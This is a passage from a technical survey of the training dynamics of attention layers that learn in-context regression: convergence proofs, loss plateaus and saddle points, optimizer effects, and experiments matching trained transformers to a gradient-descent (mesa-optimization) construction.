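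The two algorithms behave differently when the trained layer is run in a loop, as Zhang and Cao do only after training. Suppose $\sigma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, and repeated steps have reduced the loss to $0.01$. The layer still multiplies the normalised gradient by about $0.16$, but plain gradient descent, the teacher, would multiply it by only $0.001$. This difference is an advantage. The looped layer approaches the classifier with the largest margin to the nearest example, with an error in direction of order $\log n/(\alpha m)$ after $m$ passes, plus a statistical error that shrinks with the number of examples. This holds for many input distributions other than the Gaussian. The trained layer is a mesa-optimizer for a classification loss, although its training targets came from a closely related algorithm, plain gradient descent.

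*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* uses a linear layer with SARSA as the teacher. SARSA is a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts estimates of how much future reward each action brings. Its update resembles a gradient step on a squared error but treats the estimate of later rewards as a constant, so the layer that imitates it is a mesa-optimizer only in a loose sense.

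The optimal weights form a family under rescaling, as they do for the original construction. Liang and Lai prove a Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality inside a narrow tube around this family. If training starts close enough to the family, gradient flow can't travel far enough to leave the tube, and it converges exponentially to a point on the family. The proof also requires the training tasks to be varied enough that no error in one matrix can cancel an error in the other. Liang and Lai prove nothing outside the tube and name the global landscape as an open problem.

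In the experiments, the active blocks started from small random values and the other blocks started at zero. Adam still brought the active blocks to a cosine similarity of $1.000$ with the construction after $5{,}000$ randomly generated tasks. Softmax attention and a single head with the ReLU function, which sets negative scores to zero, both fell short of the teacher. Two ReLU heads matched it, and they can restore the half of the scores that one head loses, since $\operatorname{ReLU}(s) - \operatorname{ReLU}(-s) = s$.

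### Where the one-layer proof breaks down

The convergence proof for one linear layer on regression prompts starts from an exact formula for the loss, in which the output weight $a$ and the input block $B$ appear only as the product $aB$. Softmax attention generally has no such formula, because the average of a ratio of exponentials has no closed form. Its predictions also depend on $a$ and $B$ separately. On the pairs $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ with query $3$, doubling the softmax scores from $0.3$ and $0.6$ and halving the output weight changes the prediction from $3.15$ to $1.65$, while the same rescaling would not change a linear layer's prediction. Without this symmetry, training no longer preserves the balance between $a$ and $B$ that kept the linear layer away from the saddle point.

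Huang and colleagues avoid this difficulty by fixing the output weight at one. Training can then start at $B=0$, because the layer already averages the labels and can lower the loss by giving matching examples more weight. Zhang and Cao train both numbers from zero. This is the saddle point for a linear layer but not for their softmax layer, because a uniform average of the $z_i$ already points roughly in the teacher's direction. To locate the minimum, they approximate the gradients and use the Newton-Kantorovich theorem, which guarantees an exact solution near a good enough approximate one.

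The Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality can also fail. In the lookup model, the loss is lowest when the scores are infinite. If matching examples have a score advantage of $q$, the excess loss behaves like $e^{-2q}$ and the squared gradient like $e^{-4q}$, the square of the excess loss. The excess loss therefore decreases like $1/t$ instead of exponentially, consistent with the factor $1/\epsilon$ in the number of steps that Huang and colleagues need.

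The model Chen and colleagues analyze has additional symmetries. Rotating a head's keys and queries together doesn't change its attention scores, and swapping two heads doesn't change the overall output. They use a special initialization that aligns all the matrices, so they only have to track the eigenvalues.

For several linear layers with separate weights, the average loss over prompts still has a formula, but new saddle points appear. Two layers that take gradient steps of sizes $a_1$ and $a_2$ in the five-dimensional example with $N=20$ show this, though this is a calculation for one example and not a published theorem. The lowest error is about $0.36$, with steps of $0.52$ and $1.25$ in either order. A looped network must use the same step size twice, and its best choice is $0.74$, with an error of $0.50$. With separate layers that point is a saddle, because increasing one step and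 decreasing the other lowers the loss. If the two steps start equal, their gradients are equal, so the steps stay equal and gradient flow converges to the saddle.

The initial-loss condition that excluded the saddle point for one layer doesn't help here, because training can start well below the error of always answering zero and still reach a saddle at $0.50$. A looped network avoids this problem because it has only one step size, which is why Gatmiry and colleagues could prove convergence for it.

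The table compares this section's theorems. "Prompt labels" means training uses only correct answers, and "teacher" means it uses another algorithm's output.

| Work | Model and data | Start and training | What the theorem proves | Is the limit a mesa-optimizer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | One softmax head; orthonormal features; prompt labels | $B=0$; only $B$ trains, by gradient descent | Near-minimal loss; attention goes to matching inputs | No, a lookup, unless one counts kernel gradient steps |
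| Chen and colleagues | Several softmax heads; Gaussian inputs, several tasks; prompt labels | Equal keys and queries, aligned with the tasks; gradient flow | Convergence, with one task per head | Approximately, for small scores |
| *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* | Softmax heads; linear regression; prompt labels | Dynamics of a simplified two-head model | Approximation, optimality and comparison with the best predictor | Approximately, if the heads form an opposing pair |
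| Gatmiry and colleagues | Looped linear layer; Gaussian inputs; prompt labels | $u=0$, isotropic inputs; gradient flow on $A$ | Loss and weights near the global minimum for very long prompts | Yes, several preconditioned steps |
| *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* | Looped linear layer; Gaussian inputs; prompt labels | Gradient flow on $A$ | Lower loss than one layer from two passes on | Yes, several steps |
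| Nichani, Damian and Lee | Two softmax layers; discrete sequences | Layers train one at a time | A copying layer and an induction head | In form, with a step size set by the prompt |
| *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* | Many softmax layers; one fixed linear map | Small Gaussian weights; modified optimizer | Exponential decrease to an error of order $1/n$ | No, nothing to learn from the prompt |
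| Gao and colleagues | Very wide and deep transformer; any smooth enough target | Bounded random weights; gradient flow with weight decay | Small error, under unproven conditions | Undetermined |
| *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* | One softmax layer; Gaussian inputs; gradient descent as teacher | All weights zero; gradient descent | Exponential convergence to a unique minimum | Yes, one normalised step |
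| *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* | One linear layer; random decision tasks; SARSA as teacher | Near the optimal family; gradient flow | Exponential convergence to the family | Loosely, since the update is not a true gradient |

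## Analyses of the training path: saddle points, plateaus, parameterisation and optimizer

The convergence theorems describe where training ends if it goes on forever. A real run stops earlier, and what the network has learned by then depends on the path training takes. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) works out this path for one linear attention layer with several heads, trained by gradient flow on noiseless regression prompts. (The 2023 convergence theorem is by a different Zhang, with Frei and Bartlett.) The weights start small and random, except in the blocks that the construction doesn't need, which start at zero and stay there.

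They compare a layer with a merged key-query matrix in each head to a layer with separate key and query matrices, as in real transformers. With enough heads, both can compute the same functions, and both converge to the same preconditioned gradient step, but they behave very differently during training.

### One drop with a merged key-query matrix

Let $v_i$ be the value weight of head $i$ and $U_i$ the input block of its merged key-query matrix. With $g = \frac1N\sum_n y_n x_n$ as before, the prediction is $\sum_i v_i\, g^\top U_i\, x_q$. As with a single head, this is a two-layer linear network.

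Zhang, Singh and colleagues find two fixed points, where the gradient is zero and training stops. One has all weights equal to zero, and the other is the global minimum. Two is the correct count of the distinct functions the layer computes at fixed points, but more weight settings than these are fixed points. The gradient also vanishes when all value weights are zero and every $U_i$ satisfies $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda^2 U_i) = 0$, even if the $U_i$ are not zero. These extra points also predict zero on every prompt. They are saddle points, because moving one $U_i$ slightly towards $\Lambda^2$ and then giving its head a much smaller positive value weight lowers the loss. The merged layer therefore has no bad local minima, meaning points with loss above the global minimum from which no small change lowers the loss.

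When training starts from a small initialisation, the loss hardly changes for a while and then drops once. The $U_i$ of all heads become parallel, so the eight heads together compute only what one head could. During the plateau the $U_i$ are proportional to $\Lambda^2$, which is not the correct preconditioner. In the paper's four-dimensional experiments, with variances $0.4$, $0.3$, $0.2$ and $0.1$ and $31$ examples per prompt, $\Lambda^2$ weights the highest-variance direction $16$ times as strongly as the lowest. The final matrix $\Gamma^{-1}$ instead weights the lowest-variance direction $3.3$ times as strongly as the highest. A run that stops partway through the drop therefore has the wrong preconditioner as well as the wrong step size.

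### Why a smaller start means a longer plateau

The isotropic example with five dimensions and $20$ examples shows where the delay comes from. Let $a$ be the combined size of the value weights and $b$ that of the key-query matrices. Near zero the gradient flow is approximately

$$\dot a = \sqrt5\, b, \qquad \dot b = \sqrt5\, a .$$

If both start at $\varepsilon$, they grow like $\varepsilon e^{\sqrt5\, t}$ and reach a given size $A$ at time $\frac{1}{\sqrt5}\ln\frac{A}{\varepsilon}$. Each tenfold reduction of $\varepsilon$ adds $\ln 10/\sqrt5 \approx 1.03$ units of time. For unequal variances, Zhang, Singh and colleagues estimate the length of the plateau in the same way, with the Frobenius norm of $\Lambda^2$ in place of $\sqrt5$.

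For isotropic inputs and a very small start they also solve the whole path. In the example, the learned step size at time $t$ is

$$\eta(t) = \frac{e^{2\sqrt5\,t}}{1.3\,\big(e^{2\sqrt5\,t}-1\big) + \sqrt5/\varepsilon^2} .$$

It reaches half its final value at time $1.15$ for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, at $2.18$ for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and at $3.21$ for $\varepsilon = 0.001$. With the smallest of these starts, training looks like this:

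| Time | Learned step size | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000004 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.00004 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 4.97 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 3.14 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.16 |
| limit | 0.77 | 1.15 |

Over the first two units of time, the loss falls by less than one per cent. Estimates from batches of $1{,}000$ prompts have a standard error of about $0.28$, so the decrease is too small to detect. The run looks as if it has converged to a layer that always outputs zero, but two units later it has almost reached the construction.

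The logarithm also appears outside regression. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Focus and Dilution* that when training starts at distance $\varepsilon$ from a saddle point where perturbations grow exponentially in some direction, a linear approximation describes the path for a time of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The result doesn't apply at the origin when the key and query matrices are separate, because there is no exponential growth there.

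### A series of plateaus with separate matrices

In the simplest case, the key and query matrices of each head have rank one, so they reduce to two vectors $k_i$ and $q_i$. The prediction is then $\sum_i v_i\,(g^\top k_i)(q_i^\top x_q)$. Zhang, Singh and colleagues show that for $D$-dimensional inputs this layer has $2^D$ fixed points, again counted as functions, which is more than a million when $D = 20$. Each fixed point corresponds to a subset of the principal directions of the inputs (the eigenvectors of $\Lambda$). The layer handles the directions in that subset correctly and ignores the others.

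Training from a small start passes near only $D+1$ of them. One head at a time grows and aligns with the highest-variance direction that the layer has not yet learned. The loss drops, and another plateau begins. If $\lambda_d$ is the variance in direction $e_d$ and $\gamma_d$ the matching eigenvalue of $\Gamma$, the loss with $m$ directions learned is

$$L_m = \operatorname{tr}\Lambda - \sum_{d=1}^m \frac{\lambda_d^2}{\gamma_d}.$$

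In the four-dimensional experiments this gives $1.00$, $0.64$, $0.38$, $0.21$ and finally $0.14$. The paper's six simulated runs plateau at these values.

The algorithm at each plateau is

$$\hat y = g^\top\Big(\sum_{d=1}^m \gamma_d^{-1}\, e_d e_d^\top\Big)\, x_q .$$

Zhang, Singh and colleagues describe it as an approximation to principal component regression, which projects the inputs onto their $m$ highest-variance directions and fits a linear model there. Ordinary principal component regression computes those directions from the data it is given, whereas the layer stores the directions of the *training* distribution in its weights, just as the fully trained layer stores $\Gamma^{-1}$. After the first drop, the layer already takes a preconditioned gradient step, with a preconditioner that sends the unlearned directions to zero, and training extends this partial mesa-optimizer one direction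 at a time.

### How long the plateaus last

While a head learns direction $d$, its value weight and its two vectors have approximately equal lengths, and the equations reduce to one:

$$\dot v = \lambda_d^2\, v^2\,\big(1 - \gamma_d v^3\big).$$

For small $v$ the bracket is close to one and the solution is $1/v(t) = 1/v(0) - \lambda_d^2 t$, so the head takes a time of about $1/(\lambda_d^2\, v(0))$ to grow. Zhang, Singh and colleagues point out the dependence on $\lambda_d$, and the dependence on $v(0)$ follows from their equation. Dividing the initial weights by ten makes the plateau ten times as long, whereas with a merged matrix the dependence is logarithmic and the same change only adds a constant.

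The difference comes from the number of weights multiplied together. With a merged matrix, the part of the loss that drives the growth is a product of two weights, so the gradient is proportional to their size and the growth is exponential. With separate matrices, it is a product of three weights, so the gradient is proportional to the square of their size and tiny weights barely move. The starting scales in the paper's experiments are consistent with this. The merged runs start from scales as small as one millionth and are plotted over $2{,}000$ steps, while the separate runs start from scales no smaller than $0.02$ and are plotted over $10{,}000$ steps.

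There are again exceptional starts from which training never leaves the saddle. If $v$, $k$ and $q$ have exactly equal lengths, $k$ and $q$ lie along one principal direction, and the product $v\,(k^\top q)$ is negative, the head keeps shrinking towards zero. These starts correspond to the line $a=-b$ in the two-number system for next-token prediction, and a random start has probability zero of satisfying these conditions.

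Large initial weights shorten all plateaus. At the largest scales that Zhang, Singh and colleagues tried, the loss decayed from the start without plateaus or sudden drops. They suspect that practical initialisations lie between the two regimes, so real loss curves may show rounded steps.

In real transformers each head has key and query matrices of rank $R > 1$, so it can learn $R$ directions, which all share one value weight $v$. Once $v$ has grown, a new pair of key and query directions in the same head follows $\dot k = v\lambda_d^2 q$ and $\dot q = v\lambda_d^2 k$. Because $v$ is no longer small, the pair grows exponentially. Only a new head has to start from three small factors. In experiments with eight dimensions, long plateaus appeared after every second direction for $R=2$ and after every fourth for $R=4$, with short pauses or none in between. For $R=8$ only the initial plateau should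 remain, as in the merged case.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues also found plateaus when they trained the layers to predict every label in the sequence from the examples before it, rather than one query label per prompt. The formulas stay the same except that the average of $1/N$ over all lengths replaces $1/N$. For lengths from one to $31$ this average is $0.13$, so the layer learns the step that suits a prompt of about eight examples. When they repeated the original experiments with softmax attention, the loss again dropped once for the merged form and several times for the separate form, with stretches of slow training in place of flat plateaus. The softmax results are encouraging, but the experiments are small and the theory doesn't cover them.

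### When an unfinished run looks converged

The last plateau is the easiest to mistake for convergence. If a head starts with $v = 0.01$, the equation above gives times of about $625$, $1{,}111$, $2{,}500$ and $10{,}000$ to learn the directions with variances $0.4$, $0.3$, $0.2$ and $0.1$. Most of the training time is therefore spent on the last plateau, before the final and smallest drop in loss. A run that stops just before this drop has a loss of $0.21$ and has achieved $91$ per cent of the total reduction.

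For long prompts, however, this layer outputs zero for any query that points along the fourth direction. Comparing predictions on ordinary prompts would hardly reveal this error, because queries have only a small component in that direction. Comparing gradients with respect to the query would reveal it, because the fitted weight vector lacks one of its four components and its cosine with the correct vector averages about $0.85$. An experimenter who finds a flat loss and a cosine well below one should therefore consider that training may be incomplete before concluding that the network has found a different algorithm.

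The merged layer also learns the low-variance directions last, though without plateaus. According to its gradient flow equation, the error near the minimum shrinks about fifty times more slowly in the lowest-variance direction than in the highest-variance one. *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* (2025) also finds that the covariance of the inputs separates the timescales of learning and produces stages. So the variances of the data control the order in which the directions are learned, and the parameterisation determines whether the stages appear as steps in the loss.

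### How the optimizer changes the path

These analyses all describe gradient descent with tiny steps. Muon, a recent optimizer that the developers of DeepSeek-V4 have used, instead takes the gradient of each weight matrix, with momentum, and sets all of its non-zero singular values to approximately one before making the update. The size of the update then no longer depends on the size of the gradient.

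Muon's update removes the cause of the plateau. For a single number, treated as a one-by-one matrix, the update keeps only the sign of the gradient. A value weight that grows at unit speed from $\varepsilon$ to $A$ takes time $A - \varepsilon$, so making $\varepsilon$ smaller hardly changes the time. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analysed a simplified version of Muon, with exact singular values and no momentum, on the same multi-head linear attention and regression task. Gradient descent learns the heads one by one, while the simplified Muon learns them all at the same time without passing near the saddle points.

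They argue that the speed has a drawback, because learning in stages favours simple solutions. In one of their experiments, a linear network had to connect seven kinds of input with seven kinds of output, all following the same rule, but saw only $14$ of the $49$ pairings in training. Stochastic gradient descent and the simplified Muon both fitted those pairings perfectly, but only the network trained with stochastic gradient descent was also right on the unseen pairings.

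Muon may still find the construction. Only one function attains the minimum population loss on the regression task, so any optimizer that reaches that minimum must find that function. In the pairing experiment, many networks fit the training data, and the path determines which one training reaches. The choice of optimizer should therefore matter most where the training prompts don't determine the solution or where the run ends early. Plateau lengths from gradient flow are also a poor guide to runs with Adam, because Adam, like Muon, rescales gradients, though it does so entry by entry.

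Sharpness-aware minimisation moves a distance $\rho$ uphill from the current weights, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights, in order to favour flat minima. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* analyses a first-order approximation of this method on the layer with separate matrices. The fixed points stay the same under a condition that keeps the approximation from degenerating. The early growth of a head becomes

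$$\dot v = \lambda_d^2 v^2 - \frac{2\rho}{\sqrt3}\,\lambda_d^2\, v .$$

In this equation, the method slows down learning in every direction, although according to the paper's introduction it slows down the simplest features and speeds up the complex ones, which here are the low-variance directions. The method also does little to make the stages more even, because $\lambda_d^2$ multiplies both terms. With $v(0) = 0.1$ and $\rho \approx 0.043$, a direction of variance $0.1$ takes $16.3$ times as long to learn as one of variance $0.4$, compared with $16.5$ times under gradient descent. The drops are more even in the paper's simulations, so something beyond this equation must be responsible.

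The equation is also limited because a head grows only if $v$ starts above $2\rho/\sqrt3$, and below that value it shrinks back to zero. The analysis therefore needs $\rho$ to be small even compared with the initial weights, which are themselves assumed to be very small.

### Stages in the training of softmax attention

Studies of softmax attention also find several stages of training, mostly on other tasks. Chen and Luo (2025), in *From Condensation to Rank Collapse*, studied a softmax attention layer followed by a small non-linear network, trained on binary sequence classification. When all weights start at a small scale $\varepsilon$, the part of the loss that drives early training is a product of the value matrix and the network's two matrices. The key and query matrices don't appear in this product, so they stay nearly still while the others grow. Chen and Luo prove that training escapes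 the region of small weights from almost every Gaussian initialization. The escape takes a time of order $1/\varepsilon$ because the product has three factors, as with separate matrices in linear attention. The key and query matrices start to move only after the other weights have settled, and the proof assumes that those weights do settle.

This order of events doesn't occur on regression prompts. While the attention scores are near zero, softmax attention averages its inputs. The average can be informative in a classification task, but on a regression prompt it gives the mean label, which is uncorrelated with the query's label because the query input is independent of the examples and has mean zero. The value weights therefore can't learn anything useful until the scores differ between examples.

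Chen, Lin and colleagues studied next-token prediction on sequences from a Markov chain, in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. Their chain has one frequent symbol and several rare ones. A one-layer softmax transformer with small initial weights first learns how common each symbol is and predicts these frequencies whatever the context. This solution is a saddle point, so training pauses there. The attention weights then grow exponentially and focus on the frequent symbol. This focus weakens as the embeddings change, and the cycle repeats for the rarer symbols. Similar cycles appeared in training on the text collections WikiText and TinyStories.

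Training their model can also stall at a degenerate critical point if all rare symbols are exactly equally common, because the gradient then does not separate them. A slight difference in their frequencies is enough to restart training. The construction has no direct role here, because the chain is the same for all sequences and the network can store it in its weights. But the result shows that attention can stall because of symmetry in the data as well as small initial weights.

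### Saddle points and local minima

When a run stalls near a saddle point, the loss will usually start falling again with more time or a little noise. At a bad local minimum, more training doesn't help, and the experimenter has to restart from a different initialisation or use steps large enough to escape. The two are hard to tell apart because both produce a flat loss curve, and the literature on in-context regression sometimes confuses them with a third situation, in which the minimum isn't unique.

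Li, Bai and Huang (2025), in *Spin glass model of in-context learning*, report that a linear attention layer trained on few prompts easily gets trapped in one of many local minima, but their own formula for the loss rules this out. They fix the value matrix at the identity and train only the merged key-query matrix, so the prediction is linear in the trained weights and the squared loss is convex. With the small weight-decay penalty they use for their picture of the landscape, the loss has exactly one minimum. The apparent valleys probably come from how they drew the picture, which was to reduce $1{,}000$ random points from $121$ dimensions to two and interpolate between them.

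A small number of prompts doesn't determine the weights. For ten-dimensional inputs, $110$ of the weights affect the prediction, and ten prompts can fix at most ten combinations of them. Without weight decay, gradient descent can fit all ten prompts perfectly and leave the other $100$ or more combinations at their random initial values. The resulting weights depend on the initialization and fail on new prompts, but they are a global minimum of the loss on those ten prompts. Li and colleagues report directions in which the loss doesn't change, and find that these become fewer as the number of prompts grows. Solving this problem would take more varied prompts rather than more training.

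For softmax attention on regression prompts, no theorem excludes bad local minima when all weights start at random and train together. Even without them, an unlucky start can be costly. Take the lookup task from the previous section with four equally common features and independent labels of mean zero and variance one. Let the only trainable number be the score $s$ that a matching example receives, while the other examples get zero. The attention on the matching feature is $p = e^s/(e^s+3)$, and gradient flow on half the squared error gives

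$$\dot s = \tfrac43\, p\,(1-p)^2 .$$

This is always positive, so training cannot get permanently stuck from any starting point. But for very negative $s$ it is about $\frac49 e^{s}$, and a layer that starts at $s=-10$ needs roughly $50{,}000$ units of time to leave the flat region. A layer that starts at $s=0$ makes progress immediately. The delay grows exponentially with the size of the wrong initial score, which is far worse than at the saddle points above, and in practice researchers would report such a run as a failure.

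Zhang, Singh and colleagues cite two related papers from 2024 as addressing problems different from theirs. One of them, *Local to Global* by Makkuva and colleagues, studied how initialisation affects transformers trained on Markov chains. A poor local minimum in that setting would have no equivalent in the merged linear layer, whose fixed points are all saddles or global minima. It also would not be strong evidence about softmax attention on regression prompts, because a poor solution for a fixed chain may consist of stored symbol frequencies, which have no counterpart when every prompt has a new hidden weight vector.

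Song and colleagues studied the convergence of gradient descent in transformers with softmax attention, which are closer to the architecture in question. Softmax also removes the exact formula that rules out traps for linear attention. A bad local minimum in their setting would therefore make one on regression prompts more plausible, but its existence there depends on the data, and someone would have to find one for that task. The softmax runs of Zhang, Singh and colleagues are mild evidence against a trap that catches most starts, since the loss kept falling in drops from all the random starts they plotted, six for each form of the layer.

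## Experiments comparing small trained transformers with the construction

Most of the convergence theorems assume gradient flow and initial weights that already have the right blocks set to zero. Experiments can be run without either assumption. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), the published version of the 2022 work that introduced the construction, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues trained a small network in the usual way and compared the result with the construction.

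### One linear layer on regression prompts

The trained model was a single linear attention layer with separate query, key, value and projection matrices, all starting from small random entries. Each prompt had ten noiseless examples with ten-dimensional inputs drawn uniformly between $-1$ and $1$, and each Adam step used $2{,}048$ new prompts. The trained layer was compared with the construction, whose step size was tuned on $10{,}000$ prompts. The main comparisons used five random seeds.

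The first test compares the losses of the trained transformers and the construction, which agree. Both losses are far from the best possible on this task. A calculation from the input distribution shows that the best single gradient step removes only about half of the squared error of a layer that always predicts zero, while least squares would remove all of it.

The second test compares the linear models that the two layers fit to the same prompt, using the distances and cosines described in the first section. By the end of training, the linear models matched almost perfectly on $10{,}000$ new prompts.

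The third test compares the weights directly. Von Oswald and colleagues corrected for scale, then averaged the trained weights with the constructed ones. Averaging two unrelated solutions normally gives a bad network, but the averaged layer had the same loss as both originals. When plotted, the trained matrices also show the construction's block pattern, including the zero blocks, which were not imposed during training. So for this layer, the trained weights match the construction up to rescaling.

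As expected from the match in weights, the trained layer also behaved like the construction on unfamiliar prompts. When von Oswald and colleagues scaled up the test inputs, the losses of the layer and the construction rose together. By the same calculation, doubling the inputs makes the construction's squared error about five times that of always answering zero. The researchers also applied the layer and the construction repeatedly, which training had never required. Both diverged quickly, but when the researchers multiplied each update by $0.75$, both reduced the loss steadily for $50$ applications.

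### Seeds that start slowly

In a separate plot of ten seeds, some runs made almost no progress for a long time before the loss suddenly dropped to that of gradient descent. The saddle points described in the previous section are a likely cause, since the matrices are separate and the initial weights are tiny. However, that theory describes gradient flow, and these runs used Adam. With two heads instead of one, training was fast for all the seeds shown, possibly because a second head gives training another chance of a favourable start.

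Von Oswald and colleagues don't report how often runs fail, and ten seeds would be too few to tell. If each run had a one in four chance of failing, all ten would still succeed about six per cent of the time.

### Deeper linear networks on regression prompts

Trained networks with two or more layers outperform plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues explain the gain with GD++, a variant in which each layer takes a gradient step and also replaces every input $x$ by $(I - \gamma XX^\top)\,x$, where the columns of $X$ are the inputs in the prompt. One linear attention head can do both, because $XX^\top x$ is also a sum of vectors weighted by dot products.

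The replacement corrects for curvature. It changes an eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $XX^\top$ to $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$, which reduces large eigenvalues more than small ones. For prompts with $25$ examples, the reported eigenvalues range from $0.097$ to $7.712$, and the trained $\gamma$ is $0.099$. The formula maps that range to about $0.095$ to $1.50$, so the ratio between the extremes falls from $80$ to $16$. A single step size then suits all directions better, so gradient descent converges faster.

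Trained looped networks again match GD++ in their weights, but networks with five separately weighted layers match it only in behaviour. When the researchers tuned a step size and a $\gamma$ for each layer, ten numbers in all, GD++'s predictions agreed almost perfectly with the five-layer network's. But averaging the trained and constructed weights increased the loss, except for some seeds. The researchers point out that a scale factor in one layer can compensate for one in another, so a better correction might still reveal a match in the weights. The deep networks also followed GD++ less closely on inputs far outside the training range.

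Softmax attention and LayerNorm, which normalises each token before attention, both weakened the match. A single softmax head couldn't reach the loss of one gradient step. Two heads came much closer, though their loss stayed slightly above that of gradient descent. Their weights contain the opposing pair described in the section on softmax. The off-diagonal entries of the two scaled key-query matrices have opposite signs and nearly cancel, which leaves a diagonal matrix like the construction's.

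### First layers that learn to copy

All these networks received each input and its label in one token. Von Oswald and colleagues also gave a two-layer network the inputs and labels as separate tokens, so that it had to pair them itself. Its loss fell to that of one gradient step, not two, as expected if the first layer builds the pairs and only the second takes a gradient step. Just before the drop, the first layer's output at each input token became sensitive to the next token, which holds the label, and stayed insensitive to the others. The timing suggests that copying the label into the input's token made the gradient step possible.

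This training took about ten times as long as training with prepared tokens, and its speed varied widely between seeds. It failed entirely with linear attention in the first layer, so they had to use softmax there. They prove that a linear layer with the right weights can do the copying, so a construction exists that their training did not find.

Copying also appears in next-token prediction. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald and colleagues trained seven-layer softmax transformers on plain sequences, then fitted linear decoders (probes) to the first layer's output. At position $50$, a probe could recover observation $49$ almost perfectly, but the error rose quickly for earlier observations. The attention scores also show copying, since the first layer attends almost only to the current and previous tokens.

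They then hid part of the system's state, so that one observation no longer determined the next. If the state has $n_h$ dimensions and each observation has $n_s$, a linear prediction generally needs about $n_h/n_s$ consecutive observations. The first layer now retained four earlier observations instead of one. The number it retains therefore varies with the task and is roughly what a least-squares fit would need.

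### The construction for several layers

Training a single linear layer to predict the next token from prepared tokens gave much the same result as training it on regression prompts. The loss converged to that of one gradient step, and the construction fitted the layer's outputs perfectly once von Oswald and colleagues added a non-zero initial model $\Phi_0$. The trained weights had the constructed pattern plus some faint extra structure, which they attribute to a slightly different mesa-objective.

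Stacking this construction doesn't give ordinary gradient descent, because each position in a sequence can use only earlier positions. After one layer, the residual at position $5$ comes from a model fitted to the first few observations, while the residual at position $40$ comes from a model fitted to many more. A second layer that sums these residuals combines errors from different models, so the sum isn't the gradient for any single model.

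Their multi-layer construction avoids this by transforming the current observation first and taking just one gradient step at the end. Let $A = \sum_{t'<t} s_{t'} s_{t'}^\top + I/\lambda$, where $1/\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. The regularised least-squares prediction is

$$\hat s_{t+1} = \Big(\sum_{t'<t} s_{t'+1}\, s_{t'}^\top\Big)\, A^{-1} s_t .$$

A layer that takes one gradient step from zero can already multiply a vector by the bracket. It remains to compute $A^{-1}s_t$, which the earlier layers approximate by repeating

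$$z_{k+1} = z_k + \alpha\,(s_t - A z_k).$$

Each repetition needs $Az_k$, and one linear attention layer can supply it. A version with an additional momentum term converges faster.

For the sequence $1, 2, 4$ without a penalty, $A$ is $1 + 4 = 5$ and the bracket is $2 + 8 = 10$. If $\alpha = 0.1$ and $z$ starts at zero, its next four values are $0.4$, $0.6$, $0.7$ and $0.75$, and it converges to $0.8$. The predictions are $4$, $6$, $7$ and $7.5$, and the correct answer is $8$.

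Ordinary gradient descent with step size $0.1$ gives exactly the same four predictions. The two methods agree on every sequence because, without momentum, both iterations sum the same series in $I - \alpha A$ and differ only in the order of multiplication. Since their outputs always match, one has to look inside the network to tell whether it uses the algorithm that improves a model or the one that transforms the query.

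### What is inside the deep linear model

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a six-layer linear network with four heads per layer. Its merged matrices contain $3{,}200$ numbers per head, but most are close to zero, and the rest form blocks that resemble multiples of the identity matrix. They replaced each block with its average diagonal value, which left $16$ numbers per head. The compressed network had nearly the same loss as the original. Averaging its weights with those of a network trained again from the same starting point also gave nearly the same loss.

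This match in weights is between the trained network and a simplified copy of itself, not between the network and the construction. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that the $16$-number description is hard to interpret as mesa-optimization and that they couldn't connect it exactly to their multi-layer construction. The link between the network and the construction is behavioural. Six steps of the construction, tuned to minimize loss and not to imitate the network, reach almost the same error as the network at every context length.

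Linear probes tested whether the construction's intermediate results could be decoded from each layer. One set of probes predicted the next observation, and another predicted the transformed observation $A^{-1}s_t$. Both were more accurate in later layers and with longer contexts. The first result is weak evidence for the construction, since almost any network that gradually improves its prediction would show it. The second is better evidence, but it only shows that $A^{-1}s_t$ can be decoded linearly. It doesn't show that later layers use it, and other algorithms also compute approximations to it.

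The deeper linear networks of Sander and colleagues, by contrast, fell far short of gradient descent. Their sequences were noiseless, so small inaccuracies mattered more. Von Oswald and colleagues limited all activations to between $-4$ and $4$ because training was otherwise unstable. Either difference could explain the disagreement, and neither study varied them separately.

### Full transformers and the mesa-layer

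For transformers with softmax, LayerNorm and feed-forward layers, the comparison is based on behaviour and probes. Von Oswald and colleagues found that as context length grows, the error of a three-layer model falls almost exactly as it does for three steps of their construction, and the error of a seven-layer model almost exactly as it does for seven steps. The probes gave results similar to those in the linear network. But the first layer of these models copies, which leaves the seven-layer model only six layers for seven steps, so the equal numbers of layers and steps are unlikely to mean that each layer carries out one step.

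Another experiment tested whether softmax attention behaves linearly in the trained transformers. It replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear layer trained to reproduce its outputs. The replacement hardly changed the loss when the input dimension was high enough, except in the first layer, where copying depends on the softmax. This result counts against the idea that the later layers look up the most similar past observation, because a lookup needs sharply peaked attention. It is compatible with any algorithm built from linear attention.

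As a further check they designed the mesa-layer, which solves the regularised least-squares problem exactly in a single layer. For keys $k_i$, values $v_i$ and query $q_t$, it outputs

$$\Big(\sum_{i\le t} v_i k_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{i\le t} k_i k_i^\top + \tfrac1\lambda I\Big)^{-1} q_t .$$

Ordinary linear attention lacks the inverse. Computing it from scratch at every position would take a lot of computation, so the layer updates the previous inverse with each new key. For the sequence $1, 2, 4$, the layer predicts $8$ directly if the keys and values hold the right pairs and the penalty is negligible.

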